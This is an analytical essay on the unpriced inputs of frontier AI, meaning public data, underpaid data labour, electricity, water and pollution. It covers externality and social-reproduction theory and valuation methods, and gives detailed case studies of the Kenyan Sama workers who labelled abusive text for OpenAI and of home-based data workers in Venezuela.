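# The unpriced inputs of frontier AI: labour, public data, power, water and clean air

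## What counts as an unpriced input, and how to measure it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. The companies building these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, buy chips, electricity and highly paid engineers' time. They also use things they pay little or nothing for: text the public posted online, the labour of people whose pay does not cover their living costs, local water, clean air, and electricity grids shared with households.

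An unpriced input is something used to make or run AI whose supplier does not receive its full cost. The term also covers harm to people who are not suppliers in the ordinary sense, such as someone living downwind of a power station. It includes underpaid inputs as well as unpaid ones, so very low-wage work may count even though it has a price.

Economists studying smoke and feminist theorists studying housework each developed ways of thinking about such costs long before AI existed. Both approaches are easier to follow alongside an ordinary cost estimate.

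### What the usual cost figure contains

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually detailed public estimate of development costs. The team, from the research group Epoch AI and Stanford University, split the cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra into computing hardware (47–64%), research staff (29–49%) and energy (2–6%). Those models are old now and their costs look small, but the categories are still the usual ones, and the way the team calculated each one shows what the estimate leaves out.

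"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" starts from the purchase price of chips and servers and charges each model for the value they lost while the developer was using them. It therefore puts the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, although the machines cost about $800 million to buy. For staff, it estimates how much of a working year each contributor named on a model's research paper gave, and multiplies that by a typical pay package of $330,000. For energy, it multiplies the price of electricity by the power the chips draw, the overhead for cooling and the hours of use.

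The staff line covers researchers, engineers and managers. Cottier and colleagues state that it leaves out operations staff and data-centre employees. Because it starts from a list of contributors, it will also usually miss people who labelled data for an outside contractor. The formula has no line for data. Its energy line uses the price per kilowatt-hour, with no term for harm caused by the power station's exhaust, such as asthma.

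Company accounts are broader, but they do not close these gaps. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. The total is probably too low. It rests on a projected loss of $5.2 billion, but *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company later disclosed an operating loss of more than $8 billion for the year. The two loss measures deduct different things, so not all of the difference is error. Spending has since grown a great deal. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

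"Training cost" often refers only to the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that final runs accounted for about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A headline figure for training can therefore omit most of what the developer paid, as well as costs that fell on others.

Developers may pay for an input even when their accounts don't list it separately. They pay for a lot of data work, meaning human labour that collects, labels, checks or writes data for AI systems, but those payments are hard to find in the accounts. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) cites an estimate that the worldwide market for such services was $3.77 billion in 2024. If that is roughly right, the whole world's paid data work cost less that year than Anthropic alone spent on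 research computing in 2025. The unpriced part of data work is any burden on the workers and their families that their pay did not compensate.

An input that is a small expense for the developer can still be a large burden on other people. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Running costs are small compared with the cost of the chips. But a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and any pollution from the plant that supplies it affects neighbours who have no stake in the chips.

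### Externalities, from Pigou to damage accounts

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Cecil Pigou compared what an extra bit of investment yields to the investor with what it yields to society. The two can differ, and one of Pigou's examples was a railway that pays nothing for the trees burnt when its engines throw sparks into nearby woods. Economists now call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the transaction causing it.

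Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the gap, or a subsidy where the outsiders gain. With the tax in place, the railway faces the full cost of running one more train. The additional cost of one more unit is called the marginal cost, and it should govern a decision to expand. The average cost over all units can mislead badly. For example, a half-empty reservoir supplies the first factory at no cost to anybody, but the tenth factory may leave the farmers without water.

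A loss to outsiders is an externality in Pigou's sense only if it is a real resource cost. Suppose a new laboratory brings engineers to a town, and rents go up by $100 a month for 2,000 existing tenants. The tenants lose $200,000 a month and the landlords gain $200,000. This is a transfer, which moves money from one group to another without using up any extra resources. Economists call it a pecuniary externality because the harm reached the tenants only through a change in a market price. Now suppose the laboratory's diesel generators make the tenants cough. This is a real resource cost, because nobody gains the health that the tenants lose.

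Transfers still matter. Poor tenants who pay richer landlords have a fair complaint, and high rents may lead someone to build new flats, which does use bricks and labour. But adding the $200,000 transfer to the cost of the coughing would give a total with no clear meaning.

K. William Kapp, a German-American economist, thought Pigou's followers underestimated the scale of unpaid costs. In *The Social Costs of Private Enterprise* (1950), he examined industrial injuries, polluted air and water, eroded soil and unemployment, and argued that firms compete partly by shifting costs onto workers and the public. On this view, unpaid costs are a regular part of how business makes money, whereas Pigou's example of railway sparks makes them look accidental. Kapp also doubted that money values could capture all the harm, and wanted governments to set minimum standards for health and safety.

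Putting Pigou's idea into numbers for a whole economy took much longer. Nicholas Muller, Robert Mendelsohn and William Nordhaus did it for American air pollution in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (2011). Their measure is gross external damages, the money value of harm from pollution before subtracting anything polluters pay to reduce it. The procedure goes like this:

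1. Model where pollution from every source travels, how many people breathe it, and what illness, early death, crop loss and other damage follows.
2. Add one tonne of one pollutant at one source and run the model again. The rise in total damage is the marginal damage of a tonne emitted there.
3. Repeat for each pollutant and source, then multiply each marginal damage by the tonnes actually emitted.
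4. Add up the results by industry and compare them with value added, which is an industry's sales minus what it buys from other firms.

The result of this method depends heavily on location, since a tonne of pollution emitted upwind of a city harms more people than a tonne emitted in a desert. For coal-fired electricity, the largest contributor, damages came to between 0.8 and 5.6 times value added. Even at the low end, the harm nearly cancelled what the industry added to national income. The wide range also calls for caution. Most of the damage is early death, so the total depends on the value the analyst puts on a life and on the assumed link between fine particles and mortality. Researchers have since applied a similar procedure to the electricity that data centres use.

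### Social reproduction, from housework to data

Pigou also noticed that if a man marries his housekeeper, national income falls, although she goes on doing the same work.

Marilyn Waring, a New Zealand economist and former member of parliament, wrote *If Women Counted* (1988) about such oddities. It compares Tendai, a Zimbabwean girl who walks kilometres before dawn to fetch water and works until night, with Ben, an American serviceman who sits underground waiting for an order to fire nuclear missiles. The national accounts of the time counted only Ben's work as productive.

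Tendai's work is part of social reproduction, the mostly unpaid work that keeps people and communities alive, healthy and able to work. Silvia Federici, an Italian-American activist and theorist, argued in the pamphlet *Wages against Housework* (1975) that cooking, cleaning and comforting produce what an employer hires, a person fit to work, and that the employer gets this work free because everybody sees it as an act of love. Tithi Bhattacharya, who edited the collection *Social Reproduction Theory* (2017), asked who produces the worker if workers produce all the wealth. The philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in *Contradictions of Capital and Care* (2016) that this arrangement is unstable, because firms depend on care they do not pay for while the pressure for profit tends to use up the time and energy that care requires.

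Kylie Jarrett applied the argument to the internet in *Feminism, Labour and Digital Media: The Digital Housewife* (2015). People on social media keep up friendships and console one another, and the platform earns money from the record of it. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, links this to AI. His clearest example is reCAPTCHA, the test that asks web users to read distorted words or pick out images to prove that they are human. The answers have helped to train Google's image search and book scanning, and the driverless cars of its sister company Waymo. Casilli's term "inconspicuous production" more broadly covers the unnoticed part of any activity, including parts of well-paid jobs.

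Labour is hard to measure if it includes every click and every chat, because nothing marks where it stops. Margaret Reid, an American economist of the household, offered a useful test in 1934: an activity is production if you could pay somebody else to do it for you. Identifying traffic lights in a photograph passes, as does writing an encyclopaedia article. Consoling a friend mostly fails, because the friend wants you in particular, and a joke on a forum is hard to classify. The test keeps the category from covering all of social life, but it does not settle what anybody is owed, since many people write for pleasure and would do it again unpaid.

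Writers in 2026 have mostly used the broad definition. *From Machinery to Social Reproduction* (Ly, 2026) argues that AI depends on hidden workers and also on everyday care, communication and affection, which companies capture as data without recognising them as labour. The argument is theoretical and gives no way to measure how much each activity contributes to a given model. More concrete work seems to be under way. The programme for SOAS's *Social Reproduction and Artificial Intelligence Workshop* (London, June 2026) lists papers on data workers in Nairobi and annotation (labelling data) in India, as well as on domestic work and nursing.

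### Whether a price is the remedy

An economist who follows Pigou wants to put a price on harm that has none. In this view, once the polluter pays for the harm, production settles at the right level, and the only remaining objection is perhaps to the distribution of income.

Many social reproduction theorists doubt this. The word "against" in Federici's title is deliberate. She demanded a wage for housework to make it visible as work so that women could refuse it, not so that they could keep doing it at a fair rate. Laurel Ptak's *Wages for Facebook* (2014), which Casilli places in the same lineage, made the same form of demand for internet users. The organisers of the SOAS workshop point to data sovereignty, collective ownership and algorithmic accountability, which are all claims to control. They also describe AI as an "extractive system", and paying for what it extracts would not obviously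 change that.

The practical difference is large. If an AI company offered every forum user ten dollars for their posts, an economist might consider the offer generous, while a theorist of Fraser's sort would see it as extending the market into one more part of life and leaving the company in charge of what happens next. The doubters also point out that the market price of care reflects who has been doing it for little pay, so using that price can carry the old undervaluation into the new account. Economists should accept this second point on their own terms.

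Still, if we refuse to put any number on a harm, it tends to enter a budget as zero. Waring herself wanted the statistics to include unpaid work, and in later writing she trusted surveys of how people spend their time more than invented wages. We can count hours, tonnes and litres without deciding whether anyone should buy them.

Tubaro's "dual footprint" means the total impact of AI on the natural and social surroundings that supply what its production and use require. Tubaro traces both minerals and data work from Argentina and Madagascar. Argentina exports lithium to the United States, and educated Argentinians do data tasks for American platforms to earn dollars. The pay is low and comes without protection, so most keep a main job, whose local employer in effect provides the benefits that the platform does not. Madagascar exports nickel and cobalt to Japan and South Korea, and labelled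 data to France. Three quarters of its data workers have higher education, but their pay is so low relative to the cost of living in the capital that many, especially the youngest, live with their parents, and their families cover part of their living costs.

Tubaro gives no total because official statistics do not define AI or data work well enough to trace the flows. The footprint shows who is affected and where. It is stronger on labour than on minerals, because lithium goes into the batteries of most electronic devices and the footprint does not show what share of a mine to attribute to AI. Her remedy draws on both camps. She writes that AI producers would have to cover the full social costs of what they consume, which is consistent with Pigou, and she also wants due diligence laws and public reporting of how many data workers a system used, where, and at what pay.

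### What national accounts include

National accounts are the official record of what a country produces, and gross domestic product comes from them. Most countries follow the United Nations' System of National Accounts, which counts goods that a household makes for itself. These include home-grown food and, since the 1993 edition, water that someone carries home, so Tendai's morning walk would count as production today. Services that a household provides for itself, such as cooking, cleaning and looking after children, do not count unless it pays someone to do them.

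The exclusion is a choice, since statisticians already estimate a price when they think it worthwhile. For example, they estimate the rent that owner-occupiers would pay for their own homes and add it to GDP. As for housework, the UN's manual has excluded it on the grounds that it is hard to value and that including it would make the accounts less useful, since nearly every adult would count as "employed". The 2025 edition keeps unpaid household services out of GDP but encourages countries to estimate them in a separate account.

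The same edition begins to treat data as a produced asset if a firm uses them in production for more than a year. It generally values them at what the firm spent on collecting, recording, organising and storing them, and assigns no value to the thing observed. A forum post in a training set would thus enter at about the cost of downloading and cleaning it. Under the new rule, countries will record more AI investment but will still value the public's contribution to it at zero.

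### Four valuation methods

To put a figure where the accounts have none, researchers choose among four methods.

| Method | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | What the same thing sells for where people do trade it | The licence fee for one newspaper's archive, applied to a similar archive that nobody licensed |
| Replacement cost | What it would cost to produce an equivalent input again from scratch | The wages of people hired to rewrite a collection of text |
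| Damage cost | The money value of the harm done | Hospital bills and lost working days from extra asthma |
| Willingness to pay | The most that people would give up to have a good or avoid a harm | What residents would pay each month to keep a river from running low |

The choice of method often determines the result. Market price can't detect underpayment, because the low wage is the market price and the measured gap is therefore zero. Replacement cost tends to give high estimates, since it assumes that somebody would pay to replace the whole input. It is nevertheless the usual method for valuing housework, and researchers have applied it to training text. Its results depend mostly on the wage chosen. The International Labour Organization valued the world's unpaid care work at 9% of global GDP in 2018 using minimum wages, and professional rates would give a far higher figure. Damage cost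 needs a causal chain from the activity to the harm, and every link adds uncertainty. Willingness to pay rises with income, so it gives a lower value for the damage to the same dirty river when the people beside it are poor.

### Four questions for each case

A valuation is only of use if it is clear what it is a valuation of. Four questions help to pin that down.

1. Did anyone pay the supplier, and how much?
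2. Is the rest a real resource cost or a transfer?
3. Does the cost arise once, or does it grow with scaling, meaning the use of ever more computing and data to make models better?
4. Who bears it?

People who solved reCAPTCHA tests received no money, though they did get into the website they wanted. Their time is a real resource, but the site needed some defence against bots anyway, so only the time beyond the quickest workable test counts as an unpriced input to the training data. That extra time grows with web traffic and has little to do with the size of a model. Nearly everybody who browses contributes, in amounts too small to notice.

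The Madagascan data worker's case is different, because a French client did pay for the work, through a local firm, but not enough to live on. If the client paid more for the same hours, money would move from the client to the worker's family and no extra resource would be used, so the pay gap itself is a transfer. It may still be the largest injustice in the whole chain, and cheap labour also encourages clients to use more of it than they otherwise would. An injury from the work, however, would be a real cost at any wage.

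Marginal cost matters to how an unpriced input grows. Once someone has written a page, a hundred models can train on it with no further work from the writer, whereas power stations must burn fuel for every hour that the chips run. Spending on computing is growing very fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Pollution and water use need not grow at that rate, because spending is not a direct measure of electricity use and chips become more efficient. But an unpriced input tied to computing will tend to grow with it, while one that arose once shrinks relative to the other inputs.

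### Why the answers do not simply add up

Adding the results from several methods and cases into one figure for what AI "really" costs can easily count the same thing twice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data worker in Antananarivo earns $120 a month and needs $200 to live, and that her parents provide the other $80 in food and lodging. One researcher compares her pay with a living wage and finds a shortfall of $80. Another values her parents' support at replacement cost and also finds $80. Both figures are correct, but adding them to get $160 would count the same $80 twice.

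Adding damage costs to willingness to pay can also double-count the harm from pollution. A damage-cost study counts the illness near a power plant, and a willingness-to-pay study measures how much less nearby homes sell for. Part of that discount exists because buyers know about the illness, so the two figures overlap by an amount that is hard to work out. The damage figures of Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus already include willingness to pay, because they value early deaths by what people will pay for small reductions in risk, so a separate survey of what residents would pay for cleaner air would largely repeat them.

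Electricity can involve both double counting and transfers. If a new data centre leads a utility to build a power plant and charge households for it, the plant is a real cost and the higher bills are how households pay for it, so adding the two together counts the same cost twice. If bills rise by more than the plant cost, the excess is a transfer to whoever owns the existing generators, and it belongs in a separate column that names who pays and who receives it.

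## Kenyan workers who labelled abuse for ChatGPT's safety filter

OpenAI trained its early language models on internet text, some of which described rape, torture and child abuse. To keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers, the company built a detector, which needed examples that people had read and labelled. From November 2021, about three dozen workers in Nairobi read and labelled these examples for Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company. Perrigo (2023) reported on their work for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using payslips, hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI paid for their hours, but it is much less clear that anyone compensated them for how the reading affected them.

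### How labelled passages train a detector

A detector of this kind takes in a passage and gives back a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the passage belongs to a category such as sexual abuse. At first the numbers are useless. Training improves them in a loop:

1. A worker reads a passage and labels it 1 if it belongs to the category and 0 if it does not.
2. The detector scores the same passage without access to the label.
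3. A formula measures the error. The usual one takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so for a passage labelled 1, a score of 0.9 earns a penalty of about 0.1 and a score of 0.2 a penalty of about 1.6.
4. The training software adjusts the detector's internal numbers slightly to shrink the penalty, then moves on to the next passage.

After training on many thousands of labelled passages, the detector can score text that nobody has labelled. The developers test it on labelled passages they held back, and choose a cut-off score above which it blocks the text. A low cut-off catches more abuse but also blocks novels, news reports and questions from victims.

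OpenAI put the detector into ChatGPT to catch harmful answers before users saw them. It also used the Kenyan labels to help remove toxic text from training data. Perrigo notes that hundreds of people would have needed decades to go through that data by hand.

Borderline passages are especially useful for training, but they are slow to label because they have to be read closely. In March 2022 a Sama employee was labelling an erotic story about Batman's sidekick, in which a rape turns into something like consent. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document that TIME saw records no answer.

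Once the labels exist, the detector can check a billion conversations without anyone reading another passage. New languages and new kinds of misuse require new labels, so people have to do more of this work, but it need not grow in proportion to computing the way electricity use does.

### What OpenAI paid and what the workers took home

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work. Sama cancelled early, which OpenAI says reduced the final value to about $150,000. Sama split the workers into teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Most were "agents", the most junior grade, with a basic salary of $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. Perrigo calculates that agents took home $1.32 an hour after tax, or up to $1.44 if they exceeded every target. The quality analysts who checked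 their work could earn up to $2 an hour.

Take-home pay was therefore between 11% and 16% of what OpenAI paid. If the whole $150,000 was spent at the contract rate, it bought 12,000 hours of work, for which the workers together took home roughly $16,000 to $24,000. Part of the difference went to the workers' taxes, and Sama said the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. Sama also disputed the wage figures, giving a range of $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, or 12% to 30% of the rate, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top.

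Sama and the workers also disagree about the workload. Three employees said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, each from about 100 to well over 1,000 words long. Sama said the number was 70. The 12,000 hours equal about 1,330 shifts, which would yield about 93,000 passages at Sama's rate and at least 200,000 at the workers'. TIME reported that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands" of snippets, which fits Sama's figure better. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because labelling projects often give one passage to several people and workers may miss their targets.

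The workers and the companies disagree more about counselling. All four workers told Perrigo that the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read. The workers said that counselling sessions were unhelpful, and rare because the pressure to label left little time for them. One said that managers repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It also said it had understood that workers could see a counsellor one to one and refuse any task without penalty.

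Four interviews can't show how common the refusals were, but the contract makes them plausible, because a contractor paid by the hour of labelling earns nothing for the time a worker spends with a counsellor.

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI called it a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Employees said their managers instead attributed the cancellation to a newly published TIME investigation into Sama's work for Facebook.

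### Evidence of trauma among Facebook moderators

That Facebook work involved more people, and most of the medical evidence comes from it. From 2019 to 2023 Sama employed content moderators in Nairobi to review posts for violence, abuse and other prohibited material on behalf of Meta, Facebook's parent company. One of them, a former university science teacher, saw the faces of his friends only a few weeks into the job, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023).

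Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. Their lawyers filed his reports in court on 4 December 2024 (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). Of the 185 people suing Meta and Sama, 144 volunteered to be assessed, and 81% of those 144 had severe PTSD (le Grange, 2024, *Kenya*). In an affidavit that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes, Kanyanya said many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating. Other accounts of the reports mention drug and alcohol misuse and broken marriages.

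People who sue over an injury are more likely to have one, and those who volunteer for an examination may be even more likely to. The lawyers who filed the reports had an interest in the result. There was also no comparison group, and some of the moderators came from countries at war, which could also have caused their injuries.

If 81% of the 144 people had severe PTSD, 117 people had it. *Trauma Experienced by Staff at Nairobi Facebook Hub recognised in Legal Ruling* reports that about 260 moderators at the hub lost their jobs in early 2023. Even if none of the moderators whom Kanyanya did not examine had PTSD, the rate would be about 45%. The World Health Organization's surveys find that about 4% of people have PTSD at some point in their lives. Selection alone can't explain a gap that large, although over-diagnosis might explain part of it.

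Research outside the courtroom points the same way, but there is little of it. For their review, *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (2021), Miriah Steiger and colleagues found so few studies of moderators that they relied on studies of police, journalists and emergency dispatchers. Michael Bourke and Sarah Craun surveyed 600 American investigators of online child abuse in 2014 and found more symptoms among those who saw more of the material. In a 2024 survey of about 200 moderators, Ruth Spence and colleagues found that those who more often saw distressing content reported more distress and secondary trauma. Supportive coworkers seemed to weaken the link. But a survey taken at one moment can't show whether the distress came before the job, and it misses people who had already quit, who may well have been the worst affected.

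These findings do not apply directly to the OpenAI labellers, who read text for a few months, some of it fiction, while the moderators watched videos of real killings for years. The rate of PTSD among the labellers could therefore be far below 81%. Their accounts are still medically credible, because the standard American diagnostic manual accepts repeated exposure to the details of traumatic events at work as a possible cause of PTSD.

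### Putting a value on the injury

The damage-cost method needs the number of people hurt, the cost of treating them, the earnings they lose and the health they lose. It measures lost health with a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main international source of these weights, gives 0.133 for a moderate anxiety disorder and 0.523 for a severe one. A person who has the severe form for two years loses about one year of healthy life.

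The table applies this to the OpenAI project. The numbers of sessions, the price of $25 a session and the lengths of illness are assumptions. A year of healthy life counts as $2,000, roughly Kenya's annual income per person.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| People injured | 4 (the workers TIME interviewed) | 29 (81% of 36) |
| Treatment, per person | 12 sessions: $300 | 40 sessions: $1,000 |
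| Lost earnings, per person | A quarter of $240 a month for a year: $720 | All of it for two years: $5,760 |
| Lost health, per person | 0.133 for one year: $270 | 0.523 for five years: $5,230 |
| Total per person | About $1,300 | About $12,000 |
| Total for the project | About $5,000 | About $350,000 |

The injury could thus have cost anywhere from 3% of what OpenAI paid Sama to more than twice the full payment. The high case probably counts some of the harm twice, because a healthy year valued at average income already includes earnings. Without the earnings line, the high case is still about $180,000. The table also leaves out the burden on partners, children and parents, which would raise the estimates.

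Most of the range comes from not knowing how many people fell ill and for how long, which interviews with three dozen people could establish.

The low value assigned to a healthy year of life in Kenya affects the estimate even more. American health economists often value a healthy year at around $100,000, which would raise the high case to $7.8 million for the same people with the same symptoms. Using local income measures the harm in local terms, but it also makes an injury in Nairobi look cheap to a company in San Francisco.

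Legal claims are a poor substitute for this kind of estimate. The 185 moderators are seeking $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each, for unfair dismissal as well as trauma. In 2020 Facebook settled a similar claim by American moderators for $52 million, or around $5,000 for each of more than 10,000 people before legal fees.

### The Kenyan court cases

Daniel Motaung, a moderator who tried to organise a union at Sama in 2019, brought the first case in 2022. He alleges that Meta and Sama exploited him and his colleagues and damaged their mental health. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

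A larger case followed after Sama announced in January 2023 that it would not renew its $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook. In March, more than 180 moderators sued over their dismissal and alleged that Meta's next contractor, Majorel, had blacklisted them on Meta's instructions, as Nairobi Law Monthly reported. In June, Justice Byram Ongaya ruled that Facebook was their "true employer". In *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), Foxglove, a British campaign group that supported the claimants, called the decision probably the first of its kind in the world. According to the legal blog Conflict of Laws, one of the judge's reasons was that the moderators worked in Facebook's own software. He also ordered Meta to provide them with medical and psychiatric care as an interim measure.

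The two sides tried mediation in August 2023 but could not agree on a sum. That December another judge, Mathews Nduma Nderi, found that Meta had not deliberately defied an order to keep paying wages, as DW's *Kenya* reports. Meta appealed, arguing that Kenyan courts had no power over it, and lost in September 2024, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. In February 2026 the labour court postponed rulings in both cases, and Motaung's case had still not gone to trial.

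In April 2026 the court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators over alleged labour rights violations, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, called in November for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

A further 30 former moderators are suing in a separate case that became public in August 2026. They want 3.6 billion shillings (roughly $28 million, or $930,000 each), according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One employee accuses Meta and Sama of intimidation and of dismissing anyone who disobeyed.

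### Why the cost stays with the workers

Sama stopped doing content moderation in 2023 but went on labelling data for Meta's AI products. In February 2026 workers reported that they were receiving recordings from Meta's smart glasses of nudity, sex and people using the bathroom, some of whom did not know they were being filmed. According to the AI Incident Database, Meta paused the work and then ended the contract. On 16 April Sama gave notice of 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) linked them to the end of the contract. On 9 November Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the company had told its creditors it was winding down and selling its assets.

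Liquidation matters because outsourcing divides responsibility. OpenAI bought labels at an hourly rate and left wages and counselling to Sama. Sama's price had to cover any later injury, but an injury may appear only after the contract has ended, when there is no client to bill. When a contractor closes, its liquidator normally pays secured lenders first, then some wages and taxes. People with undecided injury claims wait with the other unsecured creditors for whatever is left. The "true employer" ruling is so valuable to the moderators because it gives them a claim on Meta, which can pay, but the former labellers on the OpenAI project have no such ruling.

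Confidentiality makes this worse. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* notes that the court records in the 30 workers' case include confidentiality agreements. OpenAI does not name its outsourcing firms, and the four workers who spoke to TIME stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods. A worker who thinks she isn't allowed to describe the job will find it harder to explain her symptoms to a doctor or a husband. She also can't warn the next applicant, who then accepts a wage that doesn't reflect the risk.

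Treatment is the only item in the table that would appear in anyone's accounts, quite possibly those of a public hospital such as Kenyatta National. Relatives absorb much of the lost income. Many of the moderators were migrants who risked having to leave Kenya when their jobs ended, so part of the cost may have moved to countries that never hosted the industry.

### Whether the jobs were still worth having

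The best argument for the contracts came from the workers. When Sama's managers told them that the OpenAI work was over because the company did not want to expose them to such content again, they objected. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one told Perrigo. Most moved to other tasks and lost the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs.

Experimental evidence also suggests that Sama's jobs were good by local standards. The economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar randomly assigned 1,115 young applicants in Nairobi to Sama's training with a job referral, the training alone, or neither. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) reports that people with the referral earned 37% more per month than the comparison group, and women earned 60% more. The training alone brought no gain after two and a half years, so the benefit came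 from the jobs. Pay at Sama's delivery centre was about $301 a month with benefits, or 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage.

TIME's comparison is less favourable. Agents took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. The two comparisons can both be true because Kenya sets different minimums for different jobs and places, TIME's pay figure is after tax, and the $301 is an average for a centre where few people handled violent material. The agents' $240 a month was probably near the local going rate, somewhat above or below it depending on the job chosen for comparison.

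The bonus is the closest thing to a market price for the exposure. Over five months, it comes to $350 per worker, or about $12,600 for all 36. If the low estimate of the harm is right, that more than covers it, and Sama paid for the risk. If the high estimate is right, the bonus covers less than 4% of the harm. The bonus is a fair price only if the workers knew the risk when they accepted it, which seems doubtful because the work was new and people were afraid to talk about it.

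People can also want to keep a job that hurts them, especially if they already have symptoms and need the money to treat them. The workers' objection shows that they preferred this job to the alternatives on offer, not that a safer version was too expensive. At the assumed $25 a session, weekly individual counselling for 36 people over five months would have cost $18,000, and paying Sama's full rate for the hours away from labelling would have cost another $9,000. Together that is 18% of what OpenAI paid. Counselling would not have prevented every injury, but the cost was modest for a company that was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion ten months after the work ended.

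The Kenyan government could require such protection but has reasons to hesitate. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government wants more outsourcing jobs and has effectively sided with Meta. Its fear of losing the work is reasonable, since a single decision by Meta eliminated 1,108 jobs. A rule that every buyer had to follow wherever the work was done would ease that fear, because buyers could no longer avoid paying for counselling by moving the contract to another country.

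## Data labelling done from home

Many data workers, unlike Sama's in Nairobi, have no office or monthly salary. They label images and text at home on their own computers, through a website usually called a platform. The company that runs it pays them by the task and regards them as independent contractors. Nobody has a reliable count of these workers, partly because families share accounts and some people hold several.

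Venezuela is the best-studied case. Its economy collapsed in the 2010s, just as carmakers began buying huge amounts of labelled video for self-driving cars. By mid-2018 an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with Hive Micro and Spare5, and they made up 75% of each platform's workforce, according to MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022).

### Who does the work

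Julian Posada's *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* draws on interviews with 38 data workers in 2021. Posada had set out to study all of Latin America, but most of the workers he met were in Venezuela, as he explains in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026). One of them, Olivia, had tested oil samples for the state oil company until it laid her off during the pandemic.

The work went to Venezuela partly because of poverty, but also because the country had educated people with computers. In better years the government had given schoolchildren free laptops, which families kept or resold, and it still provided free electricity and cheap internet. The platforms paid no tax there, so the Venezuelan public covered part of the cost of labelling data for foreign companies.

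*Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) compares data workers in four countries. In Venezuela they are mostly young men, often with degrees in engineering or computing. In Brazil almost two thirds are women, many of them with children and no other job. In Madagascar they mostly work in the offices of small local companies because home internet costs too much. In France the typical worker is a woman topping up a salary, and more than one in five workers there live below the poverty line.

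A related paper, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, gives earnings for three countries.

| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| With a university degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Data work is the main income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| Average monthly earnings from it | $83 | $112 | $70 |
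| Earnings go on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |

The researchers recruited people through the platforms themselves, mostly one called Microworkers, so the figures may not hold for other platforms.

### How a task reaches a worker

Posada's interviewees used three platforms, which he gave pseudonyms. On two of them, the system assigns tasks, which can appear at any hour and sometimes disappear within seconds. Workers on one platform pay $3 to $5 a month to join private groups whose software alerts them when a task appears.

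Before starting, the worker has to pass an unpaid exam, and on one platform also complete an unpaid training course and more unpaid tests. During the job, the platform mixes in items that the client has already labelled. Anyone who gets these wrong can lose access to the task, with no explanation and no appeal. In serious cases, the platform closes the account and keeps any earnings the worker has not yet withdrawn.

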